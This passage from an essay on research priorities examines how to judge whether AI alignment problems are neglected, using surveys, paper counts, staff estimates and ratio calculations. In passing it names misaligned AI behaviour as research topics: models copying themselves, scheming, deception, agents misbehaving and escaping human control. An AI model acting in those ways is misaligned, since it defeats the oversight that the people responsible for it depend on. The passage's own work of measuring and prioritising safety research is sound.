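The sign of $\beta$ is often more useful than its exact value. If $\beta$ is positive, attention pushes ratings up, so the field's own ratings understate the neglect of a little-studied problem. A critic who uses those ratings and still gets a ratio of 2.5 for B is therefore making a cautious claim, while a defender who uses them to show that every ratio is close to 1 has much weaker evidence. If $\beta$ is negative, the ratings overstate the neglect of little-studied problems, which weakens the critic's case instead.

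An analyst can't estimate $\beta$ by only comparing ratings with paper counts, because a sensible field would pay more attention to important problems even if nobody was biased. A better method would be to show half of the raters how many papers each problem has and check whether they rate the popular problems higher than the other half do. That would measure the effect of seeing the counts, but not the effect of having spent ten years among people who work on A.

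### Asking judges from other fields

In 1963, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how a government should choose between whole fields of science. US spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion to $14 billion in twelve years. The usual method was to ask a panel of specialists. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, Weinberg complains that on such panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Specialists know who does good work, but they share the same enthusiasms and invariably recommend more money for their field. The scientific literature doesn't correct this, because authors and referees tend to make the same unstated assumptions.

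Weinberg proposed separating the questions that insiders should answer from those they shouldn't. Only specialists can judge the internal criteria, which are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, the last of which he defined as how much a field contributes to the fields around it. He wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel, so that low-energy physicists would help judge high-energy physics. In the terms used here, insiders would mostly judge tractability and outsiders would help judge importance.

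For alignment research, the neighbours are people who might use the results. Engineers who monitor AI agents can tell whether a new interpretability method would help them catch a misbehaving agent, much as Weinberg expected the manager of a reactor project to judge which basic research would help build the reactor. Security engineers could similarly judge research on preventing models from copying themselves. Their judgments would be most reliable for problems they already face.

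Weinberg also applied the criteria himself. He rated high-energy physics poorly and nuclear energy so highly that he thought it deserved strong support even if its scientists were mediocre. Nuclear energy was his own field, and he admitted that he was "not unbiased". Explicit criteria make such a judgment easier to find and dispute, but they don't prevent it. People can also accept the criteria while disputing the conclusions. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with Weinberg on another important point.

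A more basic difficulty is that people in neighbouring fields may not recognize how a field will help them until much later. Weinberg's example is nuclear magnetic resonance, which became an important tool for working out chemical structures, though nobody could have guessed this when physicists discovered it. If the most important alignment problems arise only in systems not yet built, today's engineers are similarly ill-placed to see the value of solving those problems.

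Outsiders who can't judge a problem for themselves have to decide which experts to trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including their credentials), signs of bias, and past success. In alignment, most of this evidence comes from within the field. Other alignment researchers supply the agreement and most of the appraisals. An outsider can notice that one side of a debate answers every objection while the other doesn't, but Goldman warns that a polished debater can seem better informed than they are.

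Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence of whom to trust. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will be, for example, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. No comparable event has yet tested claims about the importance of an alignment problem, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. That leaves signs of bias, which can show an outsider whom to trust less but not who is right.

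### Does selection for concern discredit a judgment?

Critics of the field can argue that its members' concern is no evidence at all. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for worrying about misaligned AI. If the case is sound, 300 come away worried, and if it is unsound, 150 do. Either way, the worried people form a field, and a survey of that field would show that nearly everyone in it is worried. The proportion of the original 1,000 who became worried would distinguish the two situations, but nobody has counted the people who read the arguments and left.

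Defenders can reply that every useful field attracts people who believe its subject matters. Cardiologists tend to believe that heart disease matters, and nobody proposes that outsiders set cardiology's priorities instead. People who dismissed AI risk after a brief look are also self-selected, and they know less about it. If the arguments for AI risk are good, the people who understand them best will be worried, and excluding them would leave the question to the people least able to answer it.

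Both sides are partly right, and philosophers have studied the problem in a more general form. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that our senses are reliable. If you say there is a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking, but then I'm using eyesight to test eyesight. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Alston argues that such a check can still justify our trust, as long as our senses are in fact reliable and we don't have to prove this before we may believe what we see. But it can't persuade someone who really doubts our senses.

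This makes trust rather easy to gain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge. Whenever it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Even if it is, she doesn't seem to have learned this from her notes, and she would have written the same ones if the gauge had been broken.

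A field that checks its priorities against its own importance ratings does much the same thing. Its members may be entitled to trust their judgment if it is good, but the check gives a critic no reason to agree. If the critic has a specific reason for doubt, such as how organizers chose the respondents, more answers from the same source can't remove it, so repeating the leaders' survey with 500 people from the same circles wouldn't help.

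Alston excuses relying on circular arguments because perception and memory have no outside check. But alignment researchers' judgment can be checked, at least in principle, by other people who study the same arguments and reach their own conclusions, just as Roxanne could check her gauge by filling the tank and comparing the reading with the pump's.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence on whether studying the arguments makes people worried. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and analysed 111 responses. Field asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had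 only heard the name.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Similarly, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

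The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers may explain much of that correlation. They know the vocabulary, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their published averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. If these seven rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17.

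The correlation also doesn't show which came first. People who know a lot about astrology probably believe in it more than average, because believers are the ones who study it. Field ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations, randomly giving participants one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect. With four texts and only 87 people continuing past this stage, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

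The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for much longer, and their median estimate of the risk hardly rose. Knowing the arguments is evidently not enough to make a skeptic worried. But the organizers had recruited them because they were skeptical, so the result is weak evidence of how an undecided reader would react.

The field attracts people who already worry about AI risk, which is a good reason to discount its estimate of total risk but a weaker reason to discount its ranking of problems. Someone who joined because they feared AI takeover in general has no obvious motive to rank interpretability research above debate research. The ranking becomes suspect when people joined to work on one particular problem, or when it compares takeover with a danger that other people worry about.

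### Comparing insiders with outsiders

If selection and shared reading have biased a field, people outside it should give different answers. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks in reports by US state committees on AI with those in the documents behind the AI Risk Repository. They found committees set up by legislatures and governors in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report. They counted a risk if a report or document mentioned it at all.

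| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

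(The text of the paper gives 13% for cyberattacks and mass harm in state reports, but only the 16% in its table corresponds to a whole number of reports, three of the 18.)

The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents are in the repository because they classify risks, so they mention many. Adding up the percentages for all 24 categories shows that the average research document mentions about 8.5 of them and the average state report about 6. The difference in priorities remains when we correct for this by comparing shares of all mentions. Misaligned goals account for 5.7% of mentions in the research and none in the reports, while unequal performance accounts for 2% in the research and 8% in the reports.

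The outsiders may still be wrong. An analyst who used the reports as an importance scale would give misaligned goals a share of zero, and so a neglect ratio of zero, even if only one person in the world were working on them. The committees had aims other than comparing the world's dangers. Eleven of the 18 states wanted to promote economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services. A committee with those aims may leave misaligned AI to the federal government, or may never have heard of the problem. The second explanation is quite likely, since most of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

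The committees' members also had interests of their own. New Jersey's committee had 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. AI companies might prefer a committee to discuss training programmes rather than whether their products could escape control. An estimate based on such a committee's priorities would be independent of alignment researchers, but not of other groups with something to gain.

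The most useful outsiders have no stake in the answer and enough time to understand the question. An organizer could pick engineers and scientists at random from other fields, pay them to study the arguments for several weeks, and ask them to divide 100 points of importance among alignment problems. Both defenders and critics of current priorities should help choose the reading list, to limit its influence on the results. With random selection, the organizer would also know how many people had studied the arguments and come away unconvinced, which is the figure missing from the example of the 1,000 readers.

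### Comparing ratings of one's own area

An analyst can detect some biases without consulting outsiders. If every respondent rates every problem and says which one they work on, the analyst can compare the ratings that a problem gets from its own researchers with those it gets from everyone else. In the example with 90 researchers on A and 10 on B, the 80/20 loyalty that produced a $\beta$ of almost 0.5 would be obvious. The analyst could then score each problem using only ratings from people who don't work on it. Each problem would get 20 points, and the importance shares would correctly come out equal.

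A gap between the two sets of ratings doesn't prove bias. People who think a problem is important are more likely to choose it, and after working on it they may know things that others don't. Respondents to the 2020 survey of scenarios gave slightly higher probabilities to the scenarios closest to their own work, which fits any of these explanations. Asking researchers who have recently changed topics would help distinguish these explanations. If their rating of the old topic drops soon after they leave, without any new evidence against it, loyalty probably contributed to the higher rating.

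Leaving out a problem's own researchers also removes the best-informed ratings, and it can't correct an error the entire field shares. For example, researchers who work on debate and those who work on interpretability may have come to believe from the same essays that some third problem is hopeless or unimportant.

### Separating the criteria from the scores

Health researchers have developed ways to divide the work of setting research priorities so that no group controls the whole result. In the method of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), the organizers and funders of an exercise define its scope and criteria. Researchers propose questions and score each one against each criterion, such as whether research could answer it and how much disease the answer could prevent. A wider group, which can include members of the public, may then decide how much weight each criterion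 gets. Researchers can still give their own questions high scores, but they can't also give the most weight to the criteria on which those questions do best.

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, gives researchers a smaller role. In its partnerships, patients, carers and clinicians collect questions about a condition, check that research hasn't already answered them, and agree on about ten priorities. Researchers who don't treat patients can advise but not vote. The change in disability weights from ratings by a few health professionals to ratings by the general public followed a similar principle.

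An analyst could divide the importance formula in the same way. Forecasters from outside the field would estimate the probabilities, members of the public would judge how bad each outcome is, and alignment researchers would estimate only how much of each risk a solution would remove. Suppose insiders attribute 80% of expected harm to takeover and 20% to accidents, while outsiders attribute 40% to takeover and 60% to accidents. Solving problem X would remove 30% of the takeover risk and 5% of the accident risk, and solving problem Y would remove 5% of the takeover risk and 30% of the accident risk. The neglect ratios are based on the assumption that X and Y get equal attention and make up the whole field.

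| Who estimates what | Importance of X | Importance of Y | Neglect ratio of X | Neglect ratio of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders estimate everything | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Outsiders divide the harm | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Outsiders divide the harm, but insiders double X's effect on takeover | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Using outsiders' figures makes Y the neglected problem. But insiders can reverse the result again by exaggerating what work on X can achieve, even if the outsiders' figures stay the same. The analyst should therefore get estimates of what work on each problem can achieve from alignment researchers who work on neither, and publish them next to the estimates from X's and Y's own researchers.

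The health methods need changes before anyone uses them to measure neglect. A CHNRI score usually combines importance with the chance of success, so an analyst should use only the scores for how much harm a solution would prevent. The James Lind Alliance relies on patients who know from experience what a disease does to them. Some people have similar experience of AI failures, such as software maintainers who have dealt with a misbehaving agent, and they could say which of those failures matter most. But nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. The public would have to judge its importance from descriptions, and alignment researchers are the people best able to write them.

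## Calculating neglect when the importance estimates are uncertain

Importance estimates come out as ranges no matter how carefully an analyst collects them, and attention is harder to measure than a table of paper counts suggests. The calculation below uses real figures for both. Several problems look neglected at first, but some of that neglect disappears when we change a fairly arbitrary assumption.

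### Measuring attention

*Whose Safety?*, a study from November 2026, analysed 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. On a second reading it dropped papers in which safety was only a side issue, then put each of the remaining 2,182 in a single category. Interpretability was the largest category, with 761 papers (34.9%), ahead of red-teaming with 422 (19.3%) and alignment training with 398 (18.2%).

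When a second model categorized a sample of the papers, it chose the same broad group of categories 85% of the time, so these shares could easily be off by a few points. They also mostly describe recent work, since 59% of the papers are from 2025.

The definition of safety matters more than the classification errors. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a November 2023 search. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. *Whose Safety?* puts most research of that kind in a separate "reliability" class. Its narrower definition of safety covers only 27% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety.

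A count of main conference tracks misses workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. This one also leaves out special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish tests of AI models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which used a later collection of 1,780 safety papers, added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers because new safety research often appears first as preprints and blog posts. It gave each paper up to three categories. This describes a paper more fully, but the percentages can add up to more than 100%, so an analyst has to split each paper among its categories before calculating a neglect ratio.

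A count of papers doesn't measure how many people work on a problem or how much money it gets. A paper by one student counts as much as a paper by a team of forty with a large computing budget, and research that a company doesn't publish isn't counted.

Two sources estimate staff numbers instead. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research and assigns each to a single category. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff numbers by research agenda, using public information and about two hours' work on each agenda. The table compares these estimates with the paper counts. Staff percentages are shares of the roughly 620 people at organisations still active in 2025.

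| Problem | Papers, 2020–2025 | Staff by organisation | Staff by agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 122 (20%) | – |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | – | Over 500 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | 124 (5.7%) | – | 100 or more |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 (1.7%) | 8 (1.3%) | – |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception | 25 (1.1%) | 100 (16%) | – |
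| Control (using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) | 2 (0.1%) | 11 (1.8%) | 5–50 |

Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception account for about 1% of the papers but 16% of the staff. The first figure is probably too low because the paper count excludes the benchmark tracks, and the second is probably too high because the staff list counts all 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute as working on evaluation, although the institute also works on control.

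The same problem affects interpretability. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers, but Arb Research names 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is the interpretability team. Moving those 40 people to other categories lowers interpretability's share from 20% to 13%. About a third of everyone on the list is in a miscellaneous category, and leaving out that category instead raises interpretability's share from 20% to 30%.

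The two sources also disagree about the size of the field. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models' behaviour through training, mostly in AI companies' ordinary post-training teams. That is nearly as many as the other list gives for all technical safety research. If that list includes none of these 500 people, alignment training has 45% of the staff and interpretability 11%. One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* similarly says that many people at universities do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation.

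Figures for money are less complete. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas. We can't convert such sums into shares of total spending without knowing what everyone else spent.

### Matching papers to ratings

The importance ratings from O'Brien and colleagues' survey cover research areas that only partly correspond to the categories in the paper count. One-to-one matches are rare, so the calculation uses six problems with at least a plausible match. These problems account for 1,756 of the 2,182 papers.

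The survey has categories corresponding to interpretability (seven rated areas), alignment training (seven) and scalable oversight (five). The closest areas to agent foundations are decision theory, embedded agency and causal incentives. The closest areas to tests of dangerous capabilities and deception are the tests for weapons knowledge, for hacking, and for deception and scheming.

Red-teaming has no area of its own in the survey. The closest is defending against jailbreaks, which includes discovering them, but someone could reasonably count defending against poisoned training data or resisting adversarial inputs as red-teaming too. Training models on feedback from other AI systems is just as hard to place. The survey lists it under scalable oversight, but a reader sorting papers might well call it alignment training.

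Even a good match can hide large differences in importance ratings. Within interpretability, the average rating is 3.38 for research on its foundations and 4.38 for checking and applying its methods, but the paper count doesn't show how the 761 papers divide between the two.

### Turning ratings into shares

A rating from 1 to 5 measures agreement, so a 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a 2. To calculate a neglect ratio, we have to choose how to convert ratings into amounts of harm.

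The simplest method is to average the ratings of the matched areas and treat the averages as amounts of importance. Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception average 4.64, and the averages for all six problems add up to 22.85, so the tests get 20.3% of the total. They account for 25 of the 1,756 papers, or 1.4%, so their neglect ratio is 20.3/1.4, or about 14.

Importance is a total, however, so it might make more sense to add up the ratings of a problem's areas. A third option is to assume that each extra point on the scale means ten times as much harm. This may be reasonable, since diseases can differ in burden by a factor of more than 100.

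| Problem | Average rating | Share of the 1,756 papers | Neglect ratio, averages | Neglect ratio, ratings added up | Neglect ratio, tenfold per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.90 | 43.3% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Red-teaming | 3.75 | 24.0% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Alignment training | 3.57 | 22.7% | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.60 | 6.4% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.93 |
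| Agent foundations | 3.38 | 2.1% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception | 4.64 | 1.4% | 14 | 10 | 45 |

The averages are so similar that the first set of ratios mostly shows which problems have few papers. Adding up the ratings gives more importance to problems that the survey's designers divided into many areas. It raises alignment training's ratio from below 1 to above 1, and it makes red-teaming look heavily over-studied because only one area matched. Adding the area on poisoned data would nearly double red-teaming's ratio, from 0.16 to 0.31. With the tenfold conversion, scalable oversight no longer looks neglected, and the tests receive 65% of all importance based on three or four raters per area.

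The result of the tenfold conversion also depends on whether we convert the ratings before or after averaging them. Seven people rated feature and circuit analysis, an area of interpretability, and disagreed widely. The only sets of whole-number ratings that fit the published average (3.43) and variance (2.95) contain at least two 5s. Converting each rating first gives an importance estimate at least 12 times as high as converting the average. O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish the individual ratings, so readers can't convert them before averaging for the whole table.

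Testing for dangerous capabilities and deception is the only problem with a ratio of 10 or more under all three conversions. But this result depends on counting papers. Interpretability has 30 times as many papers as testing but only 1.2 times as many staff. Under the first conversion, testing is 36 times as neglected as interpretability by papers and 1.5 times as neglected by staff. If we count staff and add up the ratings, interpretability is more neglected than testing.

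### Using ranges

Several conversions and measures of attention are defensible, so an analyst should calculate the ratio of importance to attention using the lowest and highest reasonable values of each. The lowest ratio is the lowest importance divided by the highest attention, and the highest ratio is the highest importance divided by the lowest attention.

Suppose a problem has between 10% and 30% of the importance and gets between 2% and 5% of the attention. Its neglect ratio is between 2 (10/5) and 15 (30/2). The problem is neglected throughout this range, even though we know the ratio only to within a factor of 7.5. If it instead gets between 15% and 35% of the attention, the ratio is between 0.29 (10/35) and 2 (30/15). We then can't tell whether the problem is neglected, because it could have more than three times its proportional share of attention or only half of it.

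A quick check is whether the two ranges overlap. If the lowest importance is higher than the highest attention, every combination gives a ratio above 1. If the ranges overlap, at least one reasonable combination gives a ratio of 1.

Combining the extremes is cautious, because both inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the worst direction at once. If we treat each range as a 90% interval, with independent errors that are normally distributed on a log scale, the first ratio narrows to between 2.7 and 11 and the second to between 0.38 and 1.5, but the conclusions stay the same. This refinement is worth making only when the ranges describe random errors. The choice between papers and staff isn't random, and treating it as if it were makes the result look more precise than it is.

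For interpretability, the three conversions give 12% to 28% of the importance, and the measures of attention range from 11% to 35%. The ratio of importance to attention could therefore be anywhere from about 0.34 to 2.5, although all three ratios in the table were below 1. Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception get 14% to 65% of the importance and 1.1% to 16% of the attention. These ranges barely overlap, so on these figures the tests are likely neglected, though not for every combination of values. The importance shares for both problems are somewhat too high because they count only the six problems in the table.

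Importance shares have to add up to 100%, which limits how many problems an analyst can call neglected at once. Suppose four problems each have between 10% and 30% of the importance. An analyst who calls all four neglected because each could have 30% is assuming shares that add up to 120%.

A range that covers only the analyst's favourite conversion is too narrow, however many raters contributed to it.

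### How important would the problem have to be?

When importance is very uncertain, it helps to ask how important a problem would have to be for the claim of neglect to hold. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the problem's share of importance is larger than its share of attention. Interpretability has 34.9% of the attention, so it is neglected only if it has more than 34.9% of the importance, while a problem with 1% of the attention needs only more than 1% of the importance.

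This break-even share gives readers a specific claim to dispute. A critic who calls interpretability neglected on the basis of paper counts has to believe, as some people do, that more than a third of the harm alignment research could prevent depends on it. Control has 1.8% of the staff, so calling it neglected requires believing that more than about one part in 56 of that harm depends on it. Many people who couldn't give a precise estimate of control's importance could confidently say whether its share is that large.

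Stronger claims of neglect have higher thresholds. To say that a problem gets less than a third of its proportional share of attention, a critic has to show that its share of importance is more than three times its share of attention. Interpretability gets 34.9% of the attention, so the claim can't be true of it, because it would need more than 100% of the importance. Even if every other problem had no importance, interpretability's ratio of importance to attention would be only 2.9.

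Comparing two problems doesn't require an estimate of total importance. The tests for dangerous capabilities and deception are more neglected than interpretability unless interpretability is at least 30 times as important, measured by papers, or at least 1.2 times as important, measured by staff. A reader can easily reject the first condition and still be unsure about the second.

Tractability changes the threshold for moving effort. Under logarithmic returns, a problem deserves more effort than it gets if

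$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} \times \frac{t_i}{\bar t} > \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

where $t_i$ is the problem's tractability and $\bar t$ the average tractability of all problems, weighted by importance. With 34.9% of the attention, a problem of twice the average tractability needs more than 17.5% of the importance to deserve more effort, and a problem of half the average tractability needs more than 69.8%. In the example where the neglect ratio lies between 2 and 15, more effort is justified throughout the range only if the problem is at least half as tractable as the average.

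### Claims that need no outside benchmark

Some useful claims don't require an estimate of importance shares. They are weaker than a claim of neglect but much easier to defend.

A critic can compare what a field says is urgent with what it produces. According to *Whose Safety?*, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together make up only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%. Since this comparison uses the companies' own priorities, they have little basis to object that the critic has imposed an outside scale.

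The mismatch doesn't show whether those priorities are right, or that the work isn't happening. Many people test for dangerous capabilities without publishing at these conferences, and a company may have good reasons not to publish research on biological weapons. Some interpretability and oversight research is also meant to prevent loss of control, although it is in another category.

Low tractability could explain such a mismatch, but it doesn't explain the one for the tests well, because experts rated them above 4 for tractability. The tests may still be impractical for researchers who can't use the companies' strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers earlier access, which would make the work more tractable for them.

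A critic can also point to a problem with almost no work on it. If a problem has 0.1% of the attention, even a small amount of importance makes it neglected, so a rough argument for its importance is enough. Control is nearly absent from the main conference tracks, with two papers in six years, but not from the field as a whole. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control in its 2025 review alone, many of them preprints and blog posts, and estimates that 5 to 50 people work on it.

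We can also easily create an unstudied problem by defining it narrowly enough. Interpretability has hundreds of papers, but interpretability for one type of model in one industry may have none. The narrower problem is also less important, so its lack of papers may be reasonable. Rating scales can obscure this difference in importance, because even a tiny topic can score 4. If we add control to the six problems in the table, its average rating of 4.00 gives it 15% of the importance and a neglect ratio of about 130. The ratio is that high mainly because we gave control its own row.

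Tractability could easily overturn this kind of claim. Logarithmic returns, which imply that the first unit of effort on an untouched problem is enormously valuable, are an unreliable approximation at the start of a field. A problem may be untouched because nobody knows how to begin, or because the systems that would exhibit it don't exist yet.

A third claim concerns changes in attention. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and research on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Even without a measure of importance, a critic can ask what justified these declines. Perhaps researchers learned that agent foundations mattered less than they had thought. If nobody can name such a reason, the field may have followed the available models and money.

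These percentages are easy to misread because the total number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The shares imply that papers on interpreting and understanding models rose from 19 to about 417, while papers on agent foundations rose from six to eight, so agent foundations lost share without shrinking. The 2020 total is also so small that reclassifying two papers from that year would move agent foundations' starting share by six percentage points.

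The change also doesn't show that the earlier division was better. If a problem had too much attention in 2020, a falling share could be an improvement. Tractability is a serious alternative explanation for the change, because capable language models gave researchers systems they could attack, train and monitor. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the three areas matched to agent foundations averaged between 2.9 and 3.2 for tractability, close to neutral. A critic who wants to reverse the decline therefore has to argue both that the theory matters and that more theorists would make progress.

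### A procedure for making the claim

1. Define the problem and the field it belongs to, and say which papers, people or grants count.
2. Measure attention in at least two ways, such as papers and staff. Keep the lowest and highest shares.
3. Estimate importance without relying only on people who work on the problem. Choose the matches and conversions before calculating any ratios, and again keep the lowest and highest shares.
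4. If the two ranges overlap, state the break-even share and don't claim neglect. If importance is higher throughout, report the full range of the ratio.
5. Work out how low tractability would have to be to cancel the case for more effort, and say why you think it is higher than that.
6. Publish the inputs so that readers can replace them with their own.

A critic who skipped most of these steps might write: "Only 1% of AI safety papers test models for dangerous capabilities or deception, which makes this the most neglected problem in the field."

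Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception made up 1.1% of safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, but about 16% of staff at safety organisations worked on them in 2025. They are therefore neglected by share of papers if they carry more than 1.1% of total importance, but by share of staff only if they carry more than about 16%.
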